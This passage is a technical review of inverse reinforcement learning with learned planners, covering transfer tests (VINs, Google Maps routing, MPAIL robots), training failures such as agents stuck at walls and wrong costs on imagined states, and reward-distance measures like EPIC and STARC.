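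Both approaches estimate the same normalised reward, so neither resolves the ambiguity in the demonstrations. The sepsis experiment assumes a value for the reward of giving no treatment. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong too, even though solving the equations together estimates the normalised reward more accurately.

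## How well do these methods perform in environments they were not trained in?

The transfer experiments in the previous section used small simulated problems with a known reward, so the researchers could calculate how much of that reward an agent lost by planning with the learned one in a new environment. Tests on larger maps, real roads and robots usually measure behaviour instead, such as how often the agent reaches its goal or takes the same route as a person. Good behaviour is weaker evidence that the learned reward is correct, because a wrong reward can still produce good behaviour with the planner it was trained with.

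The tests also differ in what they changed from training. Some used new maps or a town that was not in the training data. Others kept the same environment and changed only the date of the trip, the starting position or the direction of the task.

### New grid maps

Tamar and colleagues tested VINs on new maps in 2016. They generated 5,000 random grid maps for training, with seven shortest-path demonstrations on each, and then tested the network on maps with new obstacles, starts and goals. They compared it with two reactive networks, which turn a picture of the map directly into an action without planning. One was an ordinary convolutional network with five layers. The other was a fully convolutional network whose first layer was wide enough to cover the whole map. A trip succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle:

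| Map size | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 by 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 by 28 | 97.0% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The reactive networks predicted single actions about as well as the VIN did. On the largest maps, the VIN disagreed with the expert on 11% of steps, the convolutional network on 13% and the fully convolutional network on 9%. If errors occurred at random, an 11% error rate would leave only about one in ten 20-step trips free of errors. Most of the VIN's errors must therefore have been harmless, such as taking a different path of the same length. The reactive networks made more of their errors at steps where a wrong move made the trip fail.

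A VIN is also deeper than either of its rivals, which might have explained the gap. Tamar and colleagues tested this by giving each round of value iteration its own weights, which kept the depth but no longer made every round repeat the same computation. Success on 16 by 16 maps fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. Repeating the same planning step therefore seems to matter as well as depth, especially when data are scarce.

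Planning helped less in a test on web pages, where the agent had to follow links through a children's version of Wikipedia to find the page that matched a short query. The VIN planned on a small graph of the site's main categories and combined the result with a reactive network. From the home page, where all the training trips began, it succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, compared with 1,025 for the reactive network alone. From random pages, both methods failed on more than 90% of queries, but the VIN's lead was larger, with 346 successes out of 4,000 compared with 304. Planning is more useful from these pages because the agent may first have to go back up to a broader category, while on the home page the text of each link is usually a good enough guide.

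The hardest navigation test used satellite images of Mars. Tamar and colleagues divided each image patch into a 16 by 16 grid and treated any cell with a slope of 10 degrees or more as an obstacle. The VIN received only the images and demonstrated routes, so it had to learn from the routes what a steep slope looks like. After training on 10,000 patches, it succeeded on 84.8% of trips in 1,000 held-out patches. As a baseline, they trained a separate classifier to recognise steep cells, using the true slopes as labels, and gave its output to a shortest-path planner. The planner succeeded on 90.3% of trips.

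The VIN did well to come within 5.5 percentage points of a system with labelled obstacles. But the test terrain may not have been very new. All the patches came from one area of about 210 square kilometres, which can fit only about 1,200 of them without overlap, so they must overlap heavily. Unless the test patches came from a separate part of the area, much of their terrain would also have appeared in training.

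All of these tests measured behaviour, but Tamar and colleagues also plotted the learned reward for one grid map. It was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. This pattern is sensible, but as explained earlier, the penalty at obstacles may reflect the planner's limits rather than the expert's preferences.

### A new town

Wang and colleagues tested their A*-based method with an agent that starts without a map. Its sensor reaches only three cells, so it builds one as it moves, recording how likely each cell is to be a wall, lawn, lava or empty ground. A neural network turns this map into costs, and the agent plans again after every step.

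Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 random maps and tested on 1,000 new ones. The simulated expert knew the whole map and took the lowest-cost path, with a cost of 1 for empty ground, 0.5 for lawn, 10 for lava and 100 for a wall. The baseline was maximum entropy deep IRL, which also learns costs with a neural network and plans with them. On 64 by 64 grids, their method reached the goal within twice the expert's number of steps on 95.6% of maps, compared with 86.3% for the baseline. On 16 by 16 grids, the figures were 93.0% and 85.5%.

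Both methods plan, so having a planner doesn't explain the gap. The baseline didn't build up a map over time, and its input was a count of sensor readings in each cell instead of the type of terrain, so it had little to distinguish lawn from lava. The two methods model the expert differently, which may also have contributed.

The success rate is also lenient, because an agent that drives through lava still succeeds if it arrives in time. A second measure, the typical distance between the agent's path and the expert's, reflects some of these detours and shortcuts. On the larger grids, this distance was 1.1 for the new method and 2.3 for the baseline.

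This experiment could have tested the reward itself, because the true costs were known. Wang and colleagues show pictures in which walls and lava have high costs and lawn has low ones. The pictures support this ordering, but they don't establish that lava costs about ten times as much as empty ground, and a planner needs that ratio to calculate how long a detour is worth taking.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator with several detailed towns. Wang and colleagues collected up to 100 demonstrations in each of three towns for training, used a fourth town for validation, and tested in a fifth, which had a different and larger street layout. The demonstrator was a program that took the shortest route while keeping to its lane. The towns had no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the traffic lights didn't change.

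| Method | Reached the goal in the new town | Distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy deep IRL | 89% | 4.33 |
| The same, with terrain labels | 87% | 4.75 |
| A* with a map built over time | 93% | 2.54 |

Adding labels such as "road" and "sidewalk" to the baseline's input slightly worsened its performance. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra inputs led the baseline to overfit the training towns. The new method may therefore have benefited from accumulating the labels into a map, not just from having them.

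With at most 100 test trips, the difference between 93% and 89% is no more than four trips and could easily be due to chance. The differences in path distance and single-action accuracy are more convincing. Single-action accuracy in the validation town was 94.2% for the new method and 85.3% for the original baseline. All of these results measure behaviour.

### Route recommendations in Google Maps

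In the largest test, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for a road network with about 200 million states, each a stretch of road. They trained on about 110 million routes from trips by people using Google Maps navigation.

Learning a reward has a practical advantage here. The company can compute the reward of every road segment once, store the results, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route. A learned policy would have to consider both the current road and the destination, and the system would have to run it at every step of every requested route.

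During training, however, the learner has to plan for every demonstration. Maximum margin planning does this quickly, because it needs only the best route, but it copes badly with noisy human choices. Maximum entropy IRL copes better, but soft value iteration has to take every possible route into account. Barnes and colleagues combine the two in receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which has a horizon of $H$ steps:

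1. Use Dijkstra's algorithm to find the value of the best route to the destination from every road segment.
2. Starting from those values, run $H$ rounds of soft value iteration.
3. From each point along the recorded trip, predict that the traveller will follow the soft policy for $H$ steps and then take the best remaining route.
4. Compare the predicted road segments with the recorded ones and correct the reward.

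With $H = 0$, this is maximum margin planning without the margin. With $H = 1$, it assumes the Boltzmann-rational expert from the first section, who may make a mistake in the current action but acts optimally afterwards. With an unlimited horizon, it is maximum entropy IRL.

In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two share their first stretch. If the second fork comes one step after the first, a planner with $H = 1$ compares only the best route in each direction, so it gives the separate route a probability of one half. With $H = 2$, it also counts the choice at the second fork, and each route gets one third. Raising $H$ to 3 would change nothing, because there are no more forks. Real road networks always have more forks, but distant ones may have little effect on the current choice.

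In the experiments, the method gave the most accurate routes with a horizon of 10, and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may compare many routes for the nearby part of a trip but think about the rest only roughly. That is plausible, but the differences in accuracy between horizons were too small to be strong evidence of how people plan.

A finite horizon also makes training more stable. With an unlimited horizon, the soft values can grow without bound if the penalties for using roads are too small, because the model sums over endless looping routes.

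The final system predicted the traveller's exact route on 49.6% of driving trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, which used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. Barnes and colleagues report improvements of 15.9% and 24.1%, which are relative to the baseline's accuracy and correspond to gains of about 7 and 11 percentage points.

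Most of the gain came from the form of the reward. This table gives the accuracy for driving trips in the nine test cities, where the hand-tuned baseline scored 42.7%:

| Form of the reward | Maximum margin | Horizon of 1 | RHIP | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.5% | 45.2% |
| Neural network on road features | 42.4% | 46.2% | 46.3% | 45.4% |
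| Separate correction for every road segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 49.2% |
| Neural network plus separate corrections | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.3% | 50.1% |

For any given reward, the last three columns are within one percentage point of each other. For RHIP, replacing the weighted sum with the most flexible reward added almost five points. The main benefit of RHIP over maximum entropy IRL was therefore faster training.

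The separate corrections are also the part of the reward that transfers least, because a correction for one road contains no information about a new one. Without the corrections, the neural network scored 46.3%, so about half of the improvement over the hand-tuned baseline depended on demonstrations from the same roads.

Nottingham provides another example of a reward correction that makes up for an error in the model of the world rather than describing a preference. The map data wrongly marked a useful road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. People drove through it, so the learner cancelled the penalty. This improves the recommended routes, but the reward would overrate the road if someone corrected the map.

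Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, so the main test measured how well the system predicted new trips on a road network it had already learned. The travellers were also using navigation, so their routes may partly reflect the app's suggestions. The system has a different reward model for each region of the world, and in a separate test, accuracy dropped when Barnes and colleagues tried each model in other regions. They conclude that the models had learned local preferences. However, the learned road corrections don't apply elsewhere either, so the drop alone doesn't show how much preferences differ between places.

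Nobody knows these travellers' true preferences, so the experiment measured only whether the routes matched.

### Cars that start in unfamiliar places

In ordinary adversarial imitation, the learner trains a policy network and then discards the reward. MPAIL keeps the reward and uses it to plan at every step. Han and colleagues tested whether this helps when a car is somewhere the demonstrations didn't cover.

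The simulated car learned from four demonstrations that all began within a metre of the same point and headed for a goal 14 metres away. Han and colleagues then placed it at random positions and angles in an area of 40 by 40 metres and let it drive for 10 seconds. The car with the planner reached the goal from many more of these positions than a car driven by a policy network trained by adversarial imitation. Some of the policy-network cars stayed near their starting points even when they began close to the demonstrated paths, often just because they were facing away from the goal.

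The planning car may have had an advantage over the policy network because it was given a rough model of how cars move. Han and colleagues therefore also ran a version that had to learn its model during training, so that both had the same information. This version still coped better than the policy network with unfamiliar positions, though it took longer routes when it started far away, probably because its model was inaccurate there.

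The test changed the car's starting position but kept the same goal and ground, so the car could succeed with a reward that simply favours one place. The test measured how close the car got to the goal, not whether the learned reward was right.

A second test involved a small physical car and a single 12-second demonstration of a person driving it around a course. The recording contained positions and velocities but no steering or throttle commands. Han and colleagues trained three methods in simulation and ran them on the real car without further training:

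| Method | Average distance from the path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation with a policy network | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| The same reward, used in a planner afterwards | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
| MPAIL, with the planner in training too | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

The first two rows use the same learned reward, so the improvement comes from replacing the policy network with a planner, and the reward must have contained useful information that the policy wasn't using. The difference between the second and third rows is harder to interpret. MPAIL had the planner in the loop during training, but it also used a different formula to calculate its reward from the classifier, and the second method needed hand-tuning to run on the car.

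The results come from the best five laps of each method. Even MPAIL was noticeably slower than the human driver, who averaged 1.0 m/s. The learned reward varied by only about 0.004 on the real data, compared with about 6 in the simulated tests, which means the classifier could barely distinguish the car's driving from the person's. The course was the same as in the demonstration, so the new element in this test was the switch from simulation to a real car.

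Sampling planners work less well on robots with many joints, because random action sequences are less likely to include a good one. On a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors, MPAIL learned to walk, but more slowly than the policy network did.

### Robot arms that learn by practising

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* extends this approach to robot arms that use camera images. Its method, MPAIL2, compresses the images into a short list of numbers and trains a model to predict how these numbers change when the robot moves. It learns this model, the reward and the value function together while the robot practises. A policy network generates about 5% of the plans, and the planner samples the rest. MPAIL2 also reuses data from earlier practice, whereas the first version learned only from its latest attempts.

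Each robot learned from 10 or 15 demonstrations without any recorded actions and practised on the real task, starting from nothing. For each method and task, the researchers made three separate training runs and tested success over a total of 50 trials:

| Task | MPAIL2, best version | MPAIL2, last version | Best version without the planner | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% |
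| Pick up a block and place it | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% |

With MPAIL2, the robot learned to pick up and place the block in less than 40 minutes. Cloning had an advantage because it received the demonstrator's actions, but it couldn't practise. When the robot missed a grasp, the clone carried on with the rest of the movement. MPAIL2 did the same at first, but after about 10 minutes of practice it started to try the grasp again.

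A standard reinforcement learning method that received both the demonstrator's actions and rewards from the researchers never succeeded on any of these tasks. It did reasonably well in a simpler simulation where it received the block's position instead of images, so it probably needed more practice than the experiment allowed.

The "best" figures are optimistic. The researchers saved a version every 10 episodes and afterwards picked the one with the highest success rate. Someone using the robot could identify that version only by running the same tests. The last version had a lower success rate on every task, and for pushing its rate was much lower than cloning's.

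In a simulated version of the pushing task, the planner outperformed the policy network from the same trained system early in training but did worse later. After 200 rounds of training, the planner succeeded on 70% of trials and the policy alone on 36%. After 500 rounds, the planner succeeded on 34% and the policy on 63%. The planner averages its best few plans, and late in training this average drifted away from the best single plan. Planning helped most while the reward was still changing, because the policy needed time to catch up.

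### Starting a new task with an old model

In all these tasks, the object began in a slightly different position each time, but the task stayed the same. The researchers also reversed the direction in which the robot had to push or place the block. They let the trained MPAIL2 system continue learning on the reversed task.

For pushing, the best version with a head start reached 90% after about 20 minutes, compared with 88% after 50 minutes for a robot that started from scratch. For picking and placing, the best results were 94% with the head start and 53% without it. The benefit had mostly disappeared by the end of training. The last versions scored 47% with the head start and 43% without it for picking and placing, and 64% with it and 80% without it for pushing.

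Without the planner, earlier training made the pushing task harder to learn. The best version reached 14%, compared with 53% when training from scratch. A policy that has learned to push left has to unlearn this, whereas a planner can discard the policy's proposals when they score badly under the new reward.

This kind of transfer differs from the one in the previous section because the old reward favoured the wrong direction and had to change. Knowledge that both tasks share probably carried over, such as what the block looks like and how it moves when the gripper touches it.

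*Universal Planning Networks*, by Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), reused the reward more directly. They trained an image encoder together with a planner, which uses gradient descent to find actions that bring the encoding of the predicted final image close to that of a goal image. Learning to imitate the expert therefore requires distances between encodings that are useful for planning. They then used this distance as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning, which helped agents reach new goals, including agents with quite different bodies from the one in the demonstrations. Someone still has to supply a goal image, and the distance may not capture other things the expert cared about along the way.

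### Checking the reward as well as the behaviour

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* also directly tests a learned reward, although not in a new environment. The researchers knew the true reward in the simulated pushing task, so they could check whether the learned one ranked the robot's attempts correctly. They compared two versions of the learned reward, one based on each change in what the robot observed and the other based on the robot's observation and action together.

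Early in training, both versions gave better attempts higher rewards. Late in training, the first version's reward had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the true reward, and the second's had a correlation of 0.00, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. By then the robot's actions resembled the demonstrator's whether or not the attempt went well, so they no longer helped distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The two versions succeeded equally often, so their success rates would not have revealed that the second reward had stopped tracking the task.

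## How does training fail, and what tests reveal a bad reward?

Some training failures are obvious because the planner can't reproduce the demonstrations. In others, the planner works well on the training maps but the costs are wrong, which may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

### Too few planning rounds, or too many

With its usual 3 by 3 filter, a VIN carries value one cell further in each round. After $K$ rounds, a goal more than $K$ steps away can't influence the agent's choice. When this happens, the success rate collapses beyond a certain distance. An overall average can hide this if most of the test trips are short.

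Planning for more rounds is the obvious remedy, but it makes training harder because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at every round. If the factor is 0.9, 600 rounds shrink the gradient to about $4 \times 10^{-28}$ of its original size. If it is 1.1, they enlarge it about $7 \times 10^{24}$ times.

*Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of rounds on 15 by 15 mazes. A VIN with a 3 by 3 filter found a shortest path from 55.6% of starting positions with 5 rounds, 93.4% with 20, and 71.2% with 30. Training with 30 rounds diverged when the filters were much wider and the agent had to turn before changing direction.

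Skip connections are one remedy. They let information and gradients bypass some of the layers, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, used them to train VINs with hundreds of layers. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* goes further with a network called DT-VIN. This table gives its success rates alongside those of three earlier planners, by the length of the shortest path:

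| Maze and path length | VIN | Gated network | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 by 35, up to 100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35 by 35, 100 to 200 steps | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 100% |
| 35 by 35, 200 to 300 steps | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 by 100, up to 600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 100% |
| 100 by 100, 600 to 1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100 by 100, 1,200 to 1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

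On the largest mazes, the VIN and Highway VIN were also trained with 5,000 layers, but both did best with 600, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference.

DT-VIN lets the transition weights vary from cell to cell, so they can represent a wall. It also makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1, which stops each round from multiplying the gradient. Without this restriction, training failed on every task. DT-VIN compares the expert's action with predictions from many intermediate rounds as well as the last one, so the error reaches the early rounds directly. For a path of 40 steps, it uses only rounds from the 40th onwards. Using every round gave worse results than using only the last, presumably because the planner can only guess before information about the goal reaches it.

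This training method requires the length of the shortest path. The maze demonstrations provide it because the expert always takes the shortest path, but a driver who goes around the mud does not take that path. The length of the driver's route might work instead.

Implicit differentiation avoids backpropagating through every planning round. *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* applies it to value iteration networks (VINs), so the computation for the backward pass no longer grows with the number of rounds, although the planner still has to run close to convergence.

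More recent planners cover long distances in other ways. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) plans at two time scales. The planner was trained on 25 maze layouts and tested on 20 others. Its lead over a single-level planner grew with distance, and it succeeded more often with a quarter of the computation, but the longest trips in that test covered only 13 to 16 grid cells. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a network to revise a sequence of actions repeatedly, adding each revision to the previous plan so that the gradient doesn't vanish. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the VIN to handle ambiguous observations rather than longer distances.

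Long distances are therefore much less of a problem than they were for the original VIN, at least in mazes. But the maze tests measure whether the agent reaches a known goal, and every open cell is equally good. They don't show whether a deeper planner would infer the penalty for crossing mud more accurately.

### Training runs that disagree

Lee and colleagues also found that a VIN's performance could swing between high and low from one pass over the data to the next. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended at different performance levels, and fairly small changes to the settings could make training diverge. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, by Ishida and Henriques, reports a large spread across three runs on 15 by 15 mazes, where VINs had an average success rate of 75.6% with a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points.

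Lee and colleagues attribute the instability to the VIN being a recurrent network, which applies the same operation repeatedly to its own output. Such networks are hard to train without gates that control how much old information to keep, so the researchers replaced the maximum over actions with a standard gated update. In mazes with moves in four directions, the new network found shortest paths from 99.2% of starting positions, compared with 93.9% for the VIN. It reached 95% after five passes over the data, a level the VIN never reached.

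In "Gated Path Planning Networks" (Lee et al., 2018), the gated network outperformed the value iteration network (VIN) by more with 10,000 training mazes than with 100,000. Lee et al. had expected the VIN's built-in value iteration to help when data were scarce. They suggest that the difficulty of training the VIN may have outweighed any benefit from its structure.

This remedy has a serious drawback for IRL. The gated network's internal numbers no longer represent rewards and values, so there is no reward to give to another planner. Someone who needs the reward can keep value iteration, use one of the stabilising methods above, and train with several seeds. If the resulting rewards produce different plans on new maps, none of them is reliable yet.

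### Agents that get stuck at walls

A VIN treats every action as available in every cell and compensates by learning a large penalty for walls. If the penalty is too small, value propagates through the wall and creates a local maximum, a cell that is not the goal but has a higher value than all the open cells around it.

Suppose a wall one cell thick separates the agent from the goal. Going round takes 12 steps, each with a penalty of 1. Going through would incur the wall penalty $p$ plus 1 for the final step, so the planner goes round only if $p$ is above 11. If no training map has a longer way round, $p = 12$ fits all of them. On a new map where the way round takes 20 steps, the planner chooses to go through the wall, for an apparent total penalty of 13. The agent pushes against the wall and doesn't move. Because its position and the values are unchanged, it keeps pushing indefinitely.

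Ishida and Henriques observed this behaviour in VINs trained on 4,000 mazes. They also found that in 24.6% of states, the planner scored at least one move into a wall as high as or higher than a legal move.

Their remedy, CALVIN, predicts the probability $A(s,a)$ that each action is available and multiplies the future value by it:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,A(s,a)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

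If a wall makes $A$ zero, no value can pass through it, however small the penalty. CALVIN reduced the share of states with misranked moves to 1.6% and reached the goal in 99.0% of the fully visible mazes. The gain was much less clear on images from a real robot in unfamiliar rooms, where CALVIN succeeded on 47.6% of trips and the VIN on 45.0%.

Separating the available actions from the reward should make the reward easier to interpret, because walls no longer need a low reward to explain why the expert avoids them. But CALVIN learns which actions are available partly by matching the expert's choices. If the expert always avoids lava, the network could classify entering lava as impossible instead of low-reward. The planner would then never cross lava, even if the only other route were extremely long.

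### Costs that receive no correction

Shortest-path subgradients change only the costs on the best path for each available action. On a 64 by 64 grid, four such paths of 60 cells cover at most 240 of the 4,096 cells, or about 6%. The costs of the other cells depend on how well the cost network generalises.

Training corrects some cost errors. If the network gives an unused cell too low a cost, the planner's best path may move into it. Where the expert turns away from that path, the gradient raises the cost. If the cost is too high, training doesn't correct it, because no best path enters the cell. Soft value iteration helps only a little. It gives every path some weight, but a path with a total cost 10 higher than the best one has a relative weight of $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

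The self-correction also depends on which routes the training planner can find, so switching to a more capable planner after training can produce worse routes. Suppose the mud map has a marsh that a car can enter only with a diagonal move. The true cost of crossing it is 20, but no expert has been near it, and the network predicts a cost of 2 because it looks like grass. A training planner without diagonal moves never finds this route, so nothing corrects the prediction. If someone later adds diagonal moves, the planner will choose the marsh over a detour that costs 3, and each trip will cost 17 more than the detour would have.

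A bad reward may cause no symptoms during training. One possible warning sign is that the planner starts searching more cells. According to *DAA* (2025), a paper on learning from demonstrated paths, scattered low-cost areas in a cost map force the planner to search far more of the map. But a difficult map can have the same effect.

The simplest remedy is to train with the strongest planner anyone intends to use later. Another is to keep the later planner close to familiar behaviour. For example, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* limits the size of each action to a set number of standard deviations of the demonstrated actions, so that plans stay where the model has data. However, a tight limit can also exclude good new routes.

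Evidence for this kind of exploitation comes mostly from related methods. Schwarzer and colleagues saw policies exploit high predicted rewards in situations that the labels didn't cover. The tests of the A*-based method described earlier used the same kind of planner before and after training, so they don't measure how the method's costs behave with a stronger planner.

### Costs on imagined states

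A learned dynamics model can also lead the planner to states that don't exist. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) asked what reward such states should have. The paper's example is a simple video game in which each shot gives a reward of −1, an ordinary hit gives 10 and a bullseye gives 20. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small neighbourhood, which is too small to predict the shape of an explosion correctly.

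A reward function that detects the correct explosion works perfectly in the real game. But in the model's predicted future, the explosions have the wrong shape, so the function gives them zero reward. Shooting then appears to reduce the total reward by 1 and achieve nothing. Real data can't determine what reward the misshapen explosion should get, because it never occurs in the real game.

Talvitie's solution is to run the same actions in the game and in the model. The learner then trains the reward function to give each imagined state the reward that the real game gave at the same step. If $s_t$ is the real state and $z_t$ the imagined one, the average error in the value of an action is at most

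$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big|R(s_t,a_t) - \hat{R}(z_t,a_t)\big|\Big]$$

This holds for deterministic environments when the planner chooses later simulated actions without using the state, for instance at random. The bound has no separate term for errors in the dynamics, so a wrongly predicted state does no harm if its reward is right. With a further change that stabilised the dynamics model, this training made the planner perform about as well as one with perfect dynamics, while the "perfect" reward function failed with the same flawed model.

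IRL has no true rewards to use as training targets, but a learner can still replay the recorded actions in its model and train the reward function to assign each imagined state the same reward as the matching real state.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured the problem in August 2026 with a recent type of world model. The model compresses images of a two-room environment into short lists of numbers and predicts how these change. Singh trained a cost to estimate how many steps separate two recorded frames, then tested it on imagined states from two saved versions of the model, called checkpoints:

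| Checkpoint | Error on real states | Error on imagined states | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate dynamics | 12.47 frames | 12.86 frames | 3% |
| Less accurate dynamics | 10.37 frames | 18.04 frames | 74% |
| Less accurate dynamics, cost trained on both kinds of state | 7.37 frames | 8.21 frames | 11% |

A researcher who tested only the first checkpoint would have missed the problem, as Singh initially did.

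Training on imagined states closed most of the gap, but planning with the less accurate dynamics was still poor. The repaired cost reached 34% of distant goals, compared with 14% for the model's original cost and 70% for a simpler cost based on a linear estimate of position. Singh suggests that the linear cost degrades more gradually when imagined states drift away from real ones. With the more accurate dynamics, the learned cost reached 98% of distant goals and the linear cost reached 88%.

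This is good evidence that the mismatch can be large, but the size of the effect may not carry over to IRL. Singh used one environment and one training run per checkpoint, and the cost came from the time between frames rather than from an expert's preferences.

Average prediction error doesn't reliably reveal problems in a dynamics model. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared two models whose total errors differed by only 1%. One model's errors were only in details that didn't affect the task, and the planner reached the goal 97% of the time. The other model's errors were mostly in things that did affect it, such as the agent's position, and the planner succeeded only 37% of the time. The planner used the true reward in both cases, so the difference came from the dynamics alone. In IRL, it is harder to check whether a model's errors matter because the learner doesn't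 know in advance which details matter to the expert.

*Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) notes that reaching the goal in a learned model doesn't guarantee reaching it on the real system, and uses frequent replanning to correct the model's errors. Replanning can correct a wrong prediction about where the robot will be, but it can't correct a wrong cost assigned to that position.

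Talvitie's remedy also makes the reward depend on a particular flawed model. If someone later improves that model, the reward may need retraining, like any reward that compensates for its planner's errors.

### A test procedure

The first three tests below need no new demonstrations. The fourth needs maps set aside before training, and the last needs either new demonstrations or a known true reward.

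1. **Replan with a different planner.** Give the learned reward to an exact planner on the training maps, or to one with more rounds if exact planning is too slow. Compare its predictions with the demonstrations. The mud cost learned with the two-step planner fails this test immediately. The test misses rewards that fit these maps but not others. It can also reject a correct reward if the expert really does look only two steps ahead.

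2. **Compare real and imagined states.** If the dynamics are learned, replay the recorded actions in the model and compare the cost of each imagined state with that of the real one. This misses states that the planner reaches with actions the expert never took. Running the planner's own actions in the real environment, where that is safe, covers some of them.

3. **Perturb the unvisited states.** List the cells that neither the expert nor the training planner's best paths entered. Lower their costs, individually and in connected groups, until the planned route changes. If a small reduction is enough, the route depends on a cost that no demonstration supports. A route that survives large reductions may still be wrong, because the network may have made those cells far too expensive to begin with.

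4. **Hold out whole maps.** Split the data by map instead of by trip, so that the same terrain never appears in both training and testing. Group the results by path length and include trips longer than any in training, which would reveal both the distance limit and walls with too small a penalty. If the test uses the training planner, it can miss a reward that works only with that planner. Maps from the same generator may also share the feature that hides the error.

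5. **Change the dynamics.** Block a road, reverse the controls or improve the tyres, then plan again. With better tyres, for example, the prediction depends on whether the reward penalises getting stuck or merely entering the mud. Demonstrations under the new conditions show which is right, provided the experts know that the conditions have changed. Without them, the test reveals only plans that are obviously absurd, and it always misses errors that the chosen change doesn't affect.

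### Measuring the distance between rewards

In a simulation with a known true reward, it is tempting to subtract one reward from the other and average the difference. This would penalise harmless changes such as potential shaping or doubling every reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both. It first replaces each reward with a standard form:

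$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all independent. Any shaping term cancels in the standard form. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards' standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

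EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions without needing the dynamics, but the random pairs of states it uses include transitions that could never happen. A neural-network reward may give these transitions meaningless values, which then affect the distance. The distance also depends on the chosen transitions, so it can miss an error in a rare but important state.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) addressed the first problem with a family of distances called STARC. One version puts each reward in a standard form using the construction described earlier, which shapes the reward so that its average under a reference policy is zero in every state. It then scales the results to a common size and measures the distance between them. The standard form uses the environment's dynamics, so rewards for impossible jumps don't affect the distance. They prove that the distance gives upper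 and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other.

On the mud map, with a reference policy that picks each route half the time, the standard form depends only on the difference between the routes' total costs. Scaling leaves only the sign of that difference, so the distance between two rewards is 0 if the same route has the lower total cost under both, and 1 if a different route does under each. Maps with more choices also give values in between. The next table compares the true costs, 1 for road and 4.386 for mud, with the costs under two wrong rewards. The two-step planner's reward has costs of 1 and 3.386. The single-map reward has costs of 0.5 and 2.886, which fit the three-cell map exactly.

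| Detour | True mud share | Two-step reward: exact planner's mud share | Two-step reward: distance | Single-map reward: exact planner's mud share | Single-map reward: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 0.200 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 4 cells | 0.405 | 0.649 | 1 | 0.292 | 0 |
| 5 cells | 0.649 | 0.834 | 0 | 0.405 | 1 |

Both wrong rewards have a distance of zero on the original map, and each also passes on one of the two others. A STARC distance therefore applies to only one environment, and researchers need to recalculate it in every environment that matters. The distance also doesn't measure how strongly the expert prefers one route, so the two-step reward passes on the five-cell map even though its mud share is much too high.

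With human experts, there is no true reward to compare against, but we can still use the same distances to compare rewards learned from different seeds, planners or halves of the data. A large distance shows that at least one of the rewards is wrong, but a small one may only mean that they share an error. For example, every run with the two-step planner and enough data would converge on the same mud cost of 3.386.
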